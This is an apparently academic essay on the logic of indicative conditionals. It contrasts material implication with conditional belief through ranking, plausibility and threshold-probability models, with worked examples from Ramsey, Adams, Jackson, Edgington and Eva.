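Boylan and Schultheis propose that the proposition a conditional expresses depends on where it occurs in a sentence. In "Magoo is sure that if P, then A", we evaluate the conditional relative to what Magoo is sure of in the world under discussion. Which P-worlds count as closest depends on this information. The closest P-world to the 108-inch world is the 100-inch world relative to what he is sure of when the tree is 100 inches tall, and the 116-inch world relative to what he is sure of when the tree is 116 inches tall. The two conditionals can therefore both be true in the 108-inch world.

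Linguists already use a similar idea for other expressions. Someone who says "Suzie stopped smoking" normally takes for granted that she used to smoke. Someone who says "if Suzie used to smoke, she stopped smoking" need not, because the if-clause supplies that information. Boylan and Schultheis use "local context" for the information available at a particular point in a sentence. They hold that a verb phrase like "is sure that" makes the subject's information the local context for what follows.

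They have a separate argument for this view. Suppose you learn that Alice is sure that Matt is in Los Angeles or London, but isn't sure which. You will conclude that she is sure that if Matt isn't in Los Angeles, he is in London. It would be incoherent to accept the premise and deny this conclusion. So the Qualitative Thesis should hold for everyone we talk about, not only for the speaker.

This stronger thesis would have absurd results if a conditional always expressed the same proposition, whoever we were talking about. Suppose you don't know whether it will be sunny or whether there will be a picnic. Imagine that Billy is sure of everything you are sure of, and also that there will be a picnic, but leaves open whether it will be sunny. He is sure of the material implication "it will be sunny ⊃ there will be a picnic", so by the stronger thesis he is sure of "if it's sunny, there will be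 a picnic". His live worlds are just those of your live worlds that contain a picnic, so the conditional is true in all of these. If you now learned that the conditional was false, you would have to conclude that there would be no picnic, whatever the weather, and clearly you shouldn't conclude that.

On Boylan and Schultheis's theory, Billy is sure of the conditional interpreted relative to his information, while you consider it relative to yours, so his being sure of his conditional implies nothing about yours. The plausibility account gives the same result for Alice, because it assesses her conditional beliefs by her own ordering. But a theory of what Alice believes doesn't yet explain what a conditional contributes to longer sentences, and Boylan and Schultheis accept that their thesis has exceptions there.

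### Exceptions and a disputed counterexample

Their exceptions involve nested conditionals. Suppose you don't know whether Alice came to the party, but you know that she came if and only if Billy didn't, and that either Billy didn't come or Carol did. You should be sure that if Billy came, Carol came. So you should also be sure of the material implication that either Alice didn't come or, if Billy came, Carol came. But you aren't sure of the conditional "if Alice came, then if Billy came, Carol came". It doesn't sound true, because if Alice came, Billy didn't.

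The opposite can happen too. Suppose a pack of cards is missing the jack of clubs, and we don't know what the top card is. It seems true that if the top card is black, then if it is a jack, it is the jack of spades. But it is doubtful that either the card is red or, if it is a jack, it is the jack of spades. When we assess the second half of this disjunction, we don't seem to assume that the card is black, so we still consider the red jacks.

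Neither example contradicts the two proofs, because the proofs assume that A is a fixed set of worlds. In these examples the consequent is itself a conditional, and its interpretation seems to change once we suppose the antecedent.

The conference talk *Qualifying the Qualitative Thesis*, listed by the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP, 2026), addresses the thesis more directly. Its abstract begins with the direct argument about the butler and the gardener, and adds the premise that it may not be the butler. It then states the thesis in terms of knowledge, so that when you leave P open, you can know "if P, then A" exactly when you can know P ⊃ A. The speaker promises a counterexample, but defends a qualified version of the thesis that accounts for the ambiguity of conditionals.

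The abstract doesn't describe the counterexample, but ambiguity could produce one. Suppose the second detective is sure that the butler or the gardener did it, and still thinks that the cook was standing by in case the butler lost courage. Asked who did it on the supposition that the butler didn't, she is sure that it was the gardener. Asked who would have done it if the butler had backed out, she is not sure that it would have been the gardener. This case doesn't refute a thesis restricted to the first question, which is the one B(A | P) answers.

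## When the antecedent is disbelieved, the two come apart

Someone who believes that P is false has no live P-worlds. So no live world makes P true and A false, and she believes P ⊃ A for any A, including P ⊃ not-A. But she believes "if P, then A" only if she ranks the best world where P and A are both true as more plausible than the best world where P is true and A is false. Neither world is live, so this belief depends on how she ranks worlds that aren't live, which has no effect on her plain beliefs.

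Ranks show how the two beliefs are related. A person believes P ⊃ A as firmly as she disbelieves its negation, "P and not-A". By Spohn's formula for conditional ranks,

rank(P and not-A) = rank(P) + rank(not-A | P).

The left side is the firmness of her belief in the material implication. On the right, rank(P) is the firmness of her disbelief in P, and rank(not-A | P) is the firmness of her belief in A given P. If P is open, rank(P) is 0, and she believes the material implication and the conditional equally firmly. If she disbelieves P, her belief in the material implication may come entirely from that disbelief, in which case she does not believe the conditional.

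### The butler or the cook

The first detective ranks the world where the butler is guilty at 0, the one where the gardener is guilty at 1 and the one where the cook is guilty at 2, so she disbelieves the butler's innocence to degree 1.

| Other suspect | Belief in "the butler or this suspect did it" | Belief in "if the butler didn't do it, this suspect did" |
|---|---|---|
| gardener | degree 2 | degree 1 |
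| cook | degree 1 | none |

As the previous section showed, she believes "the butler or the cook did it" but not "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did". The disjunction is false only in the gardener's world, at rank 1, so she believes it exactly as firmly as she believes that the butler is guilty. She believes "the butler or the gardener did it" more firmly, and still believes it when she supposes that the butler is innocent.

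*Logic of Conditionals* (Adams 1965) lists nine inferences that are valid for ⊃ but look absurd in English. Two of them start from the premise that John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane. The conclusion of the first is that if he doesn't arrive on that plane, he will arrive on the 11 o'clock plane. This has the same form as the inference about the cook, since the supposition contradicts the premise outright. The conclusion of the second is that if he misses the 10 o'clock plane in New York, he will still arrive on it. Here the believer holds the material implication because she believes its consequent. She also disbelieves its antecedent, since otherwise John would miss the plane and arrive on it anyway in some of her live worlds.

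### The uneaten cake

In Ramsey's cake example, from *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), two people's plain beliefs agree. A man decides not to eat a cake because he thinks it will make him ill, and we think it wouldn't. Read as a material implication, his belief that he will be ill if he eats the cake is true as long as he doesn't eat it. We don't expect him to eat it, and afterwards we know he didn't. Ramsey asks why we argue with the man or criticise him when, on this reading, he believes nothing false.

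An ordering gives an answer. These are the ranks once the man has made his decision:

| World | The man | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves the cake and stays well. | 0 | 0 |
| He eats the cake and is ill. | 1 | 2 |
| He eats the cake and stays well. | 2 | 1 |

The man and the critic both believe that the man won't eat the cake, so both believe the material implications "he eats it ⊃ he is ill" and "he eats it ⊃ he stays well". But the man believes that if he eats it he will be ill, while the critic believes he will stay well. They disagree only about worlds that both of them rule out.

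While the man was still deciding, he thought he might eat the cake. The material implication and the conditional then coincided for him, and believing either was enough to put him off eating it. This fits Ramsey's remark that someone deliberating can properly treat "if I do this, that will result" as a material implication. The two differ once the man has decided.

The same difference shows up in probabilities when the critic merely thinks the man is unlikely to eat the cake. Sisti, in *Ramsey’s Lost Counterfactual*, supposes that the critic gives probability 0.96 to the man leaving the cake, 0.01 to him eating it and being ill, and 0.03 to him eating it and staying well. The material implication "he eats it ⊃ he is ill" then has probability 0.96 + 0.01 = 0.97. But the probability that he is ill, given that he eats the cake, is only 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

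After the event, the disagreement is about a counterfactual: whether he would have been ill if he had eaten the cake. Suppose a friend shares the man's low opinion of the cake and finds him in perfect health that evening. The friend may think both "if he ate it after all, it did him no harm" and "if he had eaten it, he would have been ill". These are compatible, like the conditionals about Oswald. Ramsey gives a similar pair about a unanimous vote: if a certain man was there, he must have voted for the motion, but if he had been there, he would have voted against it. So the ranks in the table fit the counterfactual only if we take them from the time of the decision, before anyone could see how the man felt. Sisti notes that Adams later treated counterfactuals in much this way, as the past tense of indicative conditionals, and evaluated them with earlier probabilities.

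Ramsey also imagines a whole population making the man's mistake: everyone has always thought that strawberries cause stomach-ache, so nobody has ever eaten one. All their beliefs of the form "if I eat strawberries, I shall have a pain" are true as material implications, yet something seems wrong with these beliefs. Ramsey denies that it is a further fact about the world that they would have felt no pain. He can say they would have felt none only because this follows from his own rule about strawberries, which he has eaten without harm. Their fault, he thinks, is that they never experimented, because they thought they already knew the result. A person can find out that her live worlds are wrong by looking around, but to test a conditional whose antecedent she disbelieves, she may have to make the antecedent true.

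### A bet that nobody expects

Sometimes another person makes a disbelieved antecedent true. Suppose Ann and Bob are playing a card game, and each has put a coin in the pot. Ann looks at her card and either folds, which ends the game, or bets a second coin. If she bets, Bob either folds and loses his one coin or matches the bet. If he matches it, the higher card wins and the loser is down two coins. Bob has a middling card, which beats a low card and loses to a high one. He believes Ann has a low card and never bluffs, so he is sure she will fold.

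| World | Bob's rank |
|---|---|
| Ann has a low card and folds. | 0 |
| Ann has a high card and bets. | 1 |
| Ann has a low card and bets. | 2 |

Bob believes every material implication whose antecedent is that Ann bets. These include "she bets ⊃ her card is high", which would be a reason to fold, and "she bets ⊃ her card is low", which would be a reason to match the bet. He could not decide how to reply from these alone. But his ordering also gives him the conditional belief that if she bets, her card is high. So if Ann surprises him by betting, he should fold, even though he believed until then that her card was low. A player with the same plain beliefs who ranked the last two worlds in the opposite order would take the bet for a bluff and match it.

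Ann's choice may depend on this ordering too. If she has a low card and bluffs, she gains a coin if Bob takes the bet as a sign of a high card, and loses two if he takes it as a sign of a bluff. She therefore has to consider what he would believe if she bet, even though he is sure she won't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a defender of material implication might reply to examples like these. When we are certain that P is false, we have no use for thoughts that begin "if P", so we have no practice in judging them and shouldn't trust our intuitions about them. This reply is plausible when the certainty is complete. But Bob is sure of something that can turn out false in the next few seconds, and he needs to be ready for that.

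### Three patterns of inference

Material implication permits three patterns of inference that B(A | P) does not:

- Strengthening the antecedent goes from "if P, then A" to "if P and Q, then A".
- Transitivity goes from "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then A" to "if P, then A".
- Contraposition goes from "if P, then A" to "if not-A, then not-P".

All three patterns can fail, but only when the person disbelieves the conclusion's antecedent. Anyone who believes the premises also believes the corresponding material implications and, since the pattern is valid for ⊃, the material implication that corresponds to the conclusion. If she left the conclusion's antecedent open, she would then believe the conclusion itself, as the previous section proved.

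Adams gave a similar diagnosis. He thought we can safely use the classical rules unless the conclusion is a conditional and learning its antecedent would make us withdraw a premise.

Strengthening the antecedent fails for the speaker who believes that tomorrow's match is off because all the players have flu. She also believes that the match is off if it rains but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, she need not believe that it is off if all the players make a very speedy recovery. We can put the worlds where the players are ill and the match is off at rank 0, those where they recover and the match goes ahead at rank 1, and those where they recover but rain stops the match at rank 2. Ranks 0 and 1 each include worlds with rain and worlds without it. The best worlds with rain are therefore at rank 0, where the match is off, but the best worlds with both rain and a recovery are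 at rank 1, where it goes ahead. She leaves open that it will rain but disbelieves "it will rain and the players will recover".

If every two worlds are comparable, Rational Monotonicity limits these failures further. Strengthening P to "P and Q" can make a person give up A only if she believes not-Q given P. This condition holds for the speaker, who believes that the players will still be ill if it rains.

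The best-known counterexample to transitivity is Adams's. Its premises are that Smith will retire if Brown beats him in an election, and that Brown will win if Smith dies before polling day. Transitivity would give the absurd conclusion that Smith will retire if he dies before polling day. Suppose a voter thinks the election could go either way and does not expect either candidate to die.

| World | Rank |
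|---|---|
| Smith lives and wins. | 0 |
| Smith lives, Brown wins, and Smith retires. | 0 |
| Smith dies, and Brown wins. | 1 |

Smith retires in the best worlds where Brown wins, which are at rank 0. Brown wins in the only world where Smith dies, so the voter believes both premises. But Smith does not retire in that world, so the voter rejects the conclusion. She still believes the material implication "Smith dies ⊃ Smith retires", because she believes that Smith will live.

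The voter leaves open that Brown will win, so "Smith dies" is the only antecedent she disbelieves. If she hears that Smith is gravely ill and moves the last world to rank 0, some of the best worlds where Brown wins become worlds where Smith is dead. She then no longer believes the premise that Smith will retire if Brown wins, so the argument no longer misleads her.

A weaker form of transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as Cautious Transitivity, is safe. It lets us infer "if P, then A" from "if P, then Q" and "if P and Q, then A". If all the best P-worlds are Q-worlds, they are also the best worlds where P and Q are both true, so A is true in all of them. The voter can't use this rule because she doesn't believe that if Smith dies and Brown wins, Smith will retire.

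Ramsey's counterexample to contraposition comes from his 1928 note on hypothetical propositions. Someone at a meeting says that a certain man has not come. Someone else answers "not necessarily", because if he came, he would have gone by now anyway. Sisti quotes Ramsey's point that this conditional is not equivalent to "if he were still here, he wouldn't have come". We can turn both conditionals into indicatives and rank three worlds.

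| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| He didn't come, so he isn't here. | 0 |
| He came and has left. | 0 |
| He came and is still here. | 1 |

The speaker believes "if he came, he isn't here now", because at rank 0 he came and left. The contrapositive is "if he is here now, he didn't come". He is here only in the last world, and he came in that world, so the speaker rejects the contrapositive. As material implications, the two sentences exclude the same world, and the speaker believes both. The speaker again disbelieves the antecedent of the rejected conditional, having seen that the man isn't there.

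Contraposition can fail only when a person already believes A, because the contrapositive's antecedent is not-A. This explains the word "anyway" in the example. The man's absence is already settled, and the conditional adds that it would be no different if he had come. According to Sisti, contraposition fails because a conditional relies on unstated background information, and information that supports the original may not support its contrapositive.

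The general argument covers only inferences whose conclusion is a single conditional. Suppose an engine starts only if we pull both of two switches, and we leave open which we will pull. We believe it will start if we pull both. On the material reading, it follows that either it will start if we pull the left switch, or it will start if we pull the right one. We believe neither conditional, even though we don't disbelieve either antecedent. If we leave a switch unpulled, one of the two material implications is true because its antecedent is false, but we don't know which. So even with open antecedents, the match between the two beliefs does not extend to disjunctions of conditionals.

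### True but misleading

Some philosophers accept that people balk at all these conditionals but hold that they are true and only misleading to say. Grice argued for this in his 1967 lectures by pointing out that a speaker can mislead by saying something weaker than she could have said. In David Lewis's example, I want a delicious mushroom for myself, so I tell you, "You won't eat that one and live." You leave it alone, so what I said is true, but I have still tricked you.

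Thomson (1990), in *In Defense of ‘⊃’*, written in the early 1960s, considers "if Napoleon is alive, Oxford is in France". On the material reading this is true, because Napoleon is dead. Most philosophers thought that a conditional also needs some connection between its two parts, which would make this one false. But Thomson thinks that someone who knew no logic would choose the question mark if asked to mark such sentences as true, false or "?".

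To explain why they sound odd, Thomson imagines an oracle that makes statements and a recorder who writes them down, together with anything useful that follows from them. When the oracle declares that P, the recorder could also write down "if not-P, then A", but he could never use it to derive A. If the oracle later declares that not-P, the recorder has to remove the contradiction. If he erases not-P, he has nothing to combine with the conditional, and if he erases P, he loses his only ground for the conditional. Bob would be in the same position with "she bets ⊃ her card is low", which he believes only because he expects her to fold.

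In Thomson's view, inferring a conditional from the falsity of its antecedent is valid but pointless. Someone who asserts a conditional leads us to expect that he has some other reason for it that doesn't allow him simply to assert not-P or to assert A. If he has no such reason, what he says is true, but it is odd of him to say it.

He adds that we should not make the speaker's reasons part of what a conditional means, because people can believe the same conditional for different reasons. Imagine an astronomer living among people who might kill him. To impress them, he announces "if I clap my hands, there will be an eclipse", but only when he knows an eclipse is coming. His hosts believe the conditional because they think clapping causes eclipses. A visitor who knows nothing about eclipses may believe it because the astronomer is competent and too careful to clap at the wrong time.

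This is a good argument against making a particular kind of connection part of the meaning, but it does not favour ⊃ over conditional belief, since the astronomer, his hosts and the visitor all believe that there will be an eclipse given that he claps. The two accounts do differ on the Napoleon sentence. In the most plausible worlds where Napoleon is somehow alive, Oxford is still in England, so by the plausibility account we reject the sentence and accept "if Napoleon is alive, Oxford is in England". That is also odd to say, so a defender of the plausibility account also needs an explanation like Thomson's, but for fewer sentences.

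Rieger, in *Defending a Simple Theory of Conditionals*, turns the idea into a rule. A conditional has the truth conditions of P ⊃ A, but a speaker should assert it only if she knows P ⊃ A and does not know whether P is true or whether A is true. If we replace knowledge with belief, the rule permits only conditionals with open antecedents, and the speaker then believes A given P as well as P ⊃ A. But this version forbids the first detective to say "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", which a colleague might find useful. Rieger's actual rule is about knowledge, so she may say it if she does not know that the butler did it, but only if she knows that the cook didn't.

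### Surviving the antecedent

Jackson's *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (1979) also holds that "if P, then A" is true exactly when P ⊃ A is, but it rejects the usual explanation of the odd cases, that a speaker should assert the stronger of two statements when both are about equally probable. One of its counterexamples is the remark that if the sun vanishes ten minutes from now, the earth will go dark about eight minutes later. The speaker is almost certain that the sun will survive, and that claim is stronger than the material implication. By the rule, she should say only that the sun will survive, yet the conditional is perfectly good.

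The rule also fails for conditionals whose consequents the speaker believes. Someone convinced that Carter will win re-election whoever runs against him can say "if Reagan runs, Carter will be re-elected", although "Carter will be re-elected" is stronger. Exempting all conditionals with believed consequents would not help, because we would not say "if the history books are wrong, Caesar defeated Pompey in 48 BC", even though we are sure that he did.

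Jackson then compares two longer statements that both predict the sun will come up tomorrow. One adds that if it doesn't, that won't matter, and the other adds that if it doesn't, the world will end. If we read "if" as ⊃, both statements are logically equivalent to "the sun will come up tomorrow". Neither is then stronger than the other, so the rule cannot explain why only one of them is sensible.

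He replaces the rule with the notion of robustness. A statement is robust with respect to some information when it is highly probable and stays about as probable given that information. Suppose I read in the paper that Hyperion won the 4.15 race, and when George asks me who won, I say "Hyperion or Hydrogen". This is a bad answer. Now suppose instead that the name was smudged and I could read only the H. I know that Hyperion and Hydrogen are the only runners whose names begin with H, and that Hydrogen is a hopeless horse. I am still nearly sure that Hyperion won, but "Hyperion or Hydrogen" is now a good answer. If I learned that Hyperion had lost, I would still believe the disjunction in the second case, but not in the first.

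Robustness also explains the mushroom trick. From my statement that you won't eat the mushroom and live, you infer that if you eat it, you will die. This inference works only if my statement would remain probable once you had eaten the mushroom, and it would not. Jackson contrasts this with a speaker who says the same thing while crushing a poisonous mushroom underfoot. Almost certainly nobody will eat it now, but the statement is still proper because it would have remained probable if you had eaten it.

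Jackson suggests that some constructions signal what a statement is robust with respect to, much as "but" signals a contrast. "She is poor but honest" is true if she is poor and honest, even if there is no contrast between the two. Similarly, "if P, then A" is true whenever P ⊃ A is, but it also signals that P ⊃ A is robust with respect to P.

In an ordering, this condition has two parts. The speaker must believe P ⊃ A, and she must also believe it given P. Take the second part first. In any P-world, P ⊃ A is true exactly when A is true. So P ⊃ A is true in all the most plausible P-worlds exactly when A is true in all of them, which is to say that

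B(P ⊃ A | P) holds exactly when B(A | P) holds.

The other part of Jackson's condition adds nothing, because anyone who believes A given P also believes P ⊃ A. The condition is therefore just B(A | P). By the same reasoning, the probability of P ⊃ A given P equals the probability of A given P.

The equivalence depends on reading "given P" as supposing P. If Tom learned that Sally was deceiving him, he would stop believing "Sally is deceiving me ⊃ I will never believe it", although he accepts the corresponding conditional. Jackson assumes that conditional probability measures the effect of new information, but in a case like this it measures the effect of supposing the antecedent.

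### What people reject in private

Grice, Thomson and Jackson explain why a speaker should not say certain conditionals to other people. But the first detective rejects "if the butler didn't do it, the cook did" even when thinking the case over on her own. The respondent in Edgington's opinion poll also rejects a conditional after being told to ignore whether saying it would be helpful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that Grice is right about "or" and "not both". If I believe that you won't eat the mushroom, I can't consistently disbelieve "you won't eat it and live", even if it would be wrong to say it. But I can consistently reject "if you eat it, you will die". If the conditional were odd only because of conversational norms, the oddity should disappear when I consider what to believe without saying it, as it does for the other sentence. Jackson raises much the same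 objection to explanations that appeal only to conversational propriety. They don't explain why people readily infer "P or A" from P but resist inferring "if P, then A" from not-P.

Jackson's own theory does better here, because it makes robustness part of the conventional meaning of "if". A defender can say that we follow such conventions even when talking to ourselves. For example, someone who sees no contrast between poverty and honesty won't think "she is poor but honest" in private either. This could explain why the detective doesn't accept the conditional about the cook, but it explains less well why she denies it. Someone who objects to "poor but honest" will usually admit, if pressed, that the statement is true, because the woman is both poor and honest. The detective doesn't admit that the conditional about the cook is true. She says that if the butler didn't do it, the cook didn't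 either.

Edgington (2009), in *Conditionals, truth, and assertion*, agrees with Jackson that the conditional probability of A given P is crucial to understanding conditionals, but denies that P ⊃ A gives their truth conditions. On either view, people must be in some state besides believing P ⊃ A. When Ann bets, Bob says nothing and folds because he takes her bet as a sign of a high card. His belief in "she bets ⊃ her card is high" cannot explain this, since he also believed "she bets ⊃ her card is low". A defender of material implication may decline to call this further state belief in a conditional, but still needs it to explain what Bob does.

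## When belief needs only high probability

The respondent in Edgington's opinion poll was confident but not certain that Labour would lose, and most beliefs are like this. A plausibility ordering leaves out the difference between confidence and certainty, because each world is either live or not. On the threshold view, a person believes something when they give it a probability at or above a fixed threshold below 1, so they can believe that P is false and still give P some chance. On this view, believing P ⊃ A and believing "if P, then A" can differ even when P is open.

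### Adams's Thesis

Adams held that a person should accept a simple conditional "if P, then A", one whose parts contain no other conditionals, to the degree Pr(A | P), the probability of A given P. This view, known as Adams's Thesis, serves as a definition within his logic, but it is also an experimentally testable claim about how assertable English speakers find conditionals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

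Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die. How likely is it that if the die lands even, it will land on six? Only one of the three even numbers is a six, so the answer is 1/3. But the material implication is true if the die lands on 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its probability is 2/3.

We can work out the gap between the two probabilities in general. P ⊃ A is false only when P is true and A is false, so

Pr(P ⊃ A) = 1 − Pr(P) × Pr(not-A | P).

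The probability of A given P is 1 − Pr(not-A | P). Subtracting this from the first line leaves

Pr(P ⊃ A) − Pr(A | P) = Pr(not-P) × Pr(not-A | P).

For the die, the difference is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Neither factor can be negative, so P ⊃ A is never less probable than A given P. The two probabilities are equal only if P is certain or A is certain given P.

The gap is widest when P is unlikely and A is unlikely given P. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I think Sue has a 5% chance of getting a job offer and a 10% chance of declining if she gets one. The gap is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the material implication "Sue gets an offer ⊃ she declines" has probability 0.1 + 0.855 = 0.955, even though I think she is very unlikely to decline if she gets an offer.

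### Open antecedents and a threshold of 0.85

Suppose a traveller believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.85, and believes "if P, then A" when Pr(A | P) is at least 0.85. Since Pr(P ⊃ A) is never lower than Pr(A | P), she believes P ⊃ A whenever she believes "if P, then A". But she can believe P ⊃ A without believing "if P, then A", even when P is open.

Let P be "the train is late", with probability 0.2, and let A be "there is a taxi at the station", with probability 0.5 given P. She leaves P open, because not-P has a probability of only 0.8. The probability that the train is late and there is no taxi is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so P ⊃ A has probability 0.9 and she believes it. But she does not believe "if the train is late, there is a taxi", because A has a probability of only 0.5 given P.

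Preservation is the principle that fails. When she supposes that the train is late, the probability of P ⊃ A drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so she gives up a belief even though she had left P open.

The size of the drop depends on how likely P is, since

Pr(not-A | P) = Pr(P and not-A) / Pr(P).

A person's doubt about the conditional equals her doubt about the material implication divided by the probability of P. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is 95% sure that at least one of two propositions is true, and 50% sure of the first. Given that the first is false, she can be 90% sure of the second, because her doubt only doubles from 5% to 10%. So the step from "or" to "if" is fairly safe when the antecedent is about as likely as not. For the traveller, doubt grows fivefold. Doubt doesn't grow this way with ranks, because an open antecedent has rank 0 however improbable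 it is.

The traveller can even believe the opposite conditional. Suppose the probability that the train is late is 0.16, and the probability that it is late and there is no taxi at the station is 0.15. Then P ⊃ A has probability 0.85, so she believes it. She leaves P open, because not-P has probability only 0.84. But given that the train is late, the probability that there is no taxi is 0.15/0.16, or about 0.94, so she also believes "if the train is late, there is no taxi".

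There are reasons to doubt Preservation itself, so this may not be a fault in the threshold view. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) discuss someone who will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.99, you believe that it will land heads within seven flips (probability 0.992), but not within six (0.984). You leave open that the first flip will be tails. If you learn that it is, only six of the seven flips remain, so you no longer believe that the coin will land heads by the seventh. Goodman and Salow think you should give up that belief.

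Preservation would have absurd results here. Suppose your live worlds are those where heads first comes up on one of the first seven flips. In one of them the first six flips are all tails, so you leave open that this will happen. By Preservation, you must then believe that if the first six flips are tails, the seventh will be heads, which nobody who knows that the coin is fair should believe. A defender of Preservation could say that you shouldn't have believed that heads would come up within seven flips. But the same argument works for any other number of flips, so you could have no beliefs about how long the flipping will last.

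### What orderings and probabilities share

Despite these differences, the two approaches give the same logic for simple conditionals. Adams defines the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of "if P, then A" as 1 minus Pr(A | P). An inference is valid in his sense if the uncertainty of the conclusion can never exceed the total uncertainty of the premises. If you are at least 99% sure of each of two premises, you can be at least 98% sure of anything that validly follows from them. The valid inferences among simple conditionals are those of system P, which also hold for B(A | P).

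Turning ranks into probabilities shows why they agree. We pick a small number e and give each world of rank n a probability proportional to e^n. With e = 0.01, the first detective gives the butler's guilt a probability of about 0.99, the gardener's about 0.0099 and the cook's about 0.0001. Given that the butler is innocent, the gardener is guilty with probability about 0.99. With finitely many worlds, as e approaches 0, Pr(A | P) approaches 1 exactly when rank(P and A) is lower than rank(P and not-A). So ranks describe a limiting case, in which each world is overwhelmingly more probable than all less plausible worlds put together.

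Ordinary probabilities are rarely like this, so Rational Monotonicity fails for them. Suppose that 20% of ravens are chicks, that half of the chicks can fly, and that all the adults can. Then 90% of ravens can fly. With a threshold of 0.85, you believe that a bird can fly if it is a raven, and you leave open that a raven is a chick, but you don't believe that a bird can fly if it is a raven chick. The numbers are the same as in the traveller's case, because Preservation is a special case of Rational Monotonicity.

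The conditional beliefs of someone with a threshold need not obey system P. Adams allows a conclusion to be as uncertain as its premises combined, whereas a threshold sets the same limit for premises and conclusion. Suppose there are ten people at a party. Eight are musicians who speak both French and German. The other two aren't musicians, and one speaks only French and the other only German. If you pick someone at random, the probability that they are a musician is 8/9 given that they speak French, and 8/9 given that they speak German, but only 8/10 given that they speak French or German. Someone with a threshold of 0.85 would therefore believe the first two conditionals but not the third, which violates system P's Or rule.

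A weaker rule holds when the cases exclude each other. If you believe A given "P and Q" and given "P and not-Q", you also believe A given P, because A's probability given P is a weighted average of its probabilities in those two cases. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* explains that this is one of the rules of system O, which has been central to the study of threshold belief since the philosopher James Hawthorne's work in 1996.

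### The lottery

The And rule fails too, which leads to the lottery paradox, first described by the philosopher Henry Kyburg in 1961. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and a person believes whatever has a probability above 0.98. Each ticket loses with probability 0.99, so she believes of each one that it will lose. She also believes that some ticket will win, so her 101 beliefs can't all be true.

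An ordering avoids the contradiction, but if the 100 worlds are equally plausible, the person has no belief about whether any given ticket will lose. The same would be true with a million tickets. Some philosophers accept that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. Others, such as Richard Jeffrey, have given up all-or-nothing belief and kept only degrees of confidence. Thomas Kroedel suggests that high probability permits, but doesn't require, believing that a ticket will lose. Someone can be permitted to hold each of two beliefs without being permitted to hold both.

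For some probabilities, a threshold causes no such trouble. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) work out when a person who believes everything above a threshold also believes everything that follows from her beliefs. They assume finitely many worlds, each with some probability, and a threshold above 1/2. The condition is that each world her beliefs leave open is more probable than all the worlds they rule out combined. If her beliefs leave n worlds open, the total probability of those worlds must be greater than n/(n + 1). In a fair lottery, the condition holds only if her beliefs leave every world open.

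Suppose a fourth detective gives the butler probability 0.58, the gardener 0.28 and the cook 0.14, and has a threshold of 0.85. She believes "the butler or the gardener did it", which has probability 0.86. Each of their two worlds is more probable than the cook's, so she also believes whatever follows from her beliefs. But if the butler is innocent, the probability that the gardener did it is 0.28/0.42, or 2/3, which is below her threshold. So she does not believe "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", even though she leaves the butler's innocence open. Preservation can therefore fail even for someone who believes everything that follows from her beliefs.

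### Antecedents with probability zero

Pr(A | P) is undefined when P has probability 0, the case Ramsey treated as an exception. Suppose a detective is completely certain that the butler did it. Her probabilities then don't determine how likely anyone else is to have done it if he didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adams gave every conditional with such an antecedent probability 1. But then she should fully accept both "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did" and "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener didn't".

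Edgington sees no use for such conditionals, though she allows that people may pretend in conversation to leave P open for the sake of a hearer who does. But Bob had a use for one in the card game, and his ranks determined what he should believe.

Within probability theory, Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probabilities as basic and defined ordinary probabilities from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spohn objects that this approach lacks both a reasonable notion of independence and a complete account of how conditional probabilities change.

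A simpler option is to give every possible antecedent a probability above 0. If Bob thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that Ann will bet, he can use his probabilities to work out what to believe if she does. This works well for someone who has such small probabilities, but many people who are sure of something could not say how small the remaining chance is, and a plausibility ordering doesn't require them to.

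### Eva's argument for Stalnaker's logic

A threshold can also help to decide which inferences with "if" are valid. Eva (2020), in *The Logic of Conditional Belief*, starts from four premises:

- A person should believe a proposition exactly when its probability reaches a threshold between 1/2 and 1.
- She should believe "if P, then A" exactly when Pr(A | P) reaches the threshold, and disbelieve it exactly when Pr(not-A | P) does.
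- She should never believe all the premises of a valid inference with one or two premises while disbelieving its conclusion.
- There is some way of reasoning that guarantees she will not break any of these norms.

The third premise is a weak consistency norm. Eva accepts that one can reasonably believe of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose. But in a lottery with two tickets, nobody should believe at once that the first will lose, that the second will lose, and that one of them will win. Eva leaves open how many tickets a lottery must have before inconsistency becomes acceptable.

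It follows that an inference with one or two premises is invalid if, at every threshold, people can believe its premises while disbelieving its conclusion. Eva tests 22 forms of inference in this way.

With a belief threshold of t, modus ponens passes if t × t is greater than 1 − t, which requires a threshold above about 0.618. This is because A has probability at least t × t if P and "if P, then A" each have probability at least t, and a person disbelieves A only if its probability is at most 1 − t. Combining "if P, then A" and "if P, then C" into "if P, then A and C" needs a threshold above 2/3. Strengthening the antecedent, contraposition, transitivity and the step from "or" to "if" fail at every threshold. All the axioms of Stalnaker's logic pass if the threshold is above 2/3, and Eva concludes that this logic is the strongest logic of conditionals we can accept given the four premises.

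The argument is better at ruling out logics than at supporting one. An inference passes if people who believe its premises never disbelieve its conclusion, even if the premises give them little reason to believe it. With a belief threshold of 0.7, I might assign probability 0.7 to P, 0.7 to A given P, and only 0.49 to A. Modus ponens passes at this threshold, although I believe both premises and neither believe nor disbelieve the conclusion. So the argument does not show that a logic weaker than Stalnaker's would be wrong.

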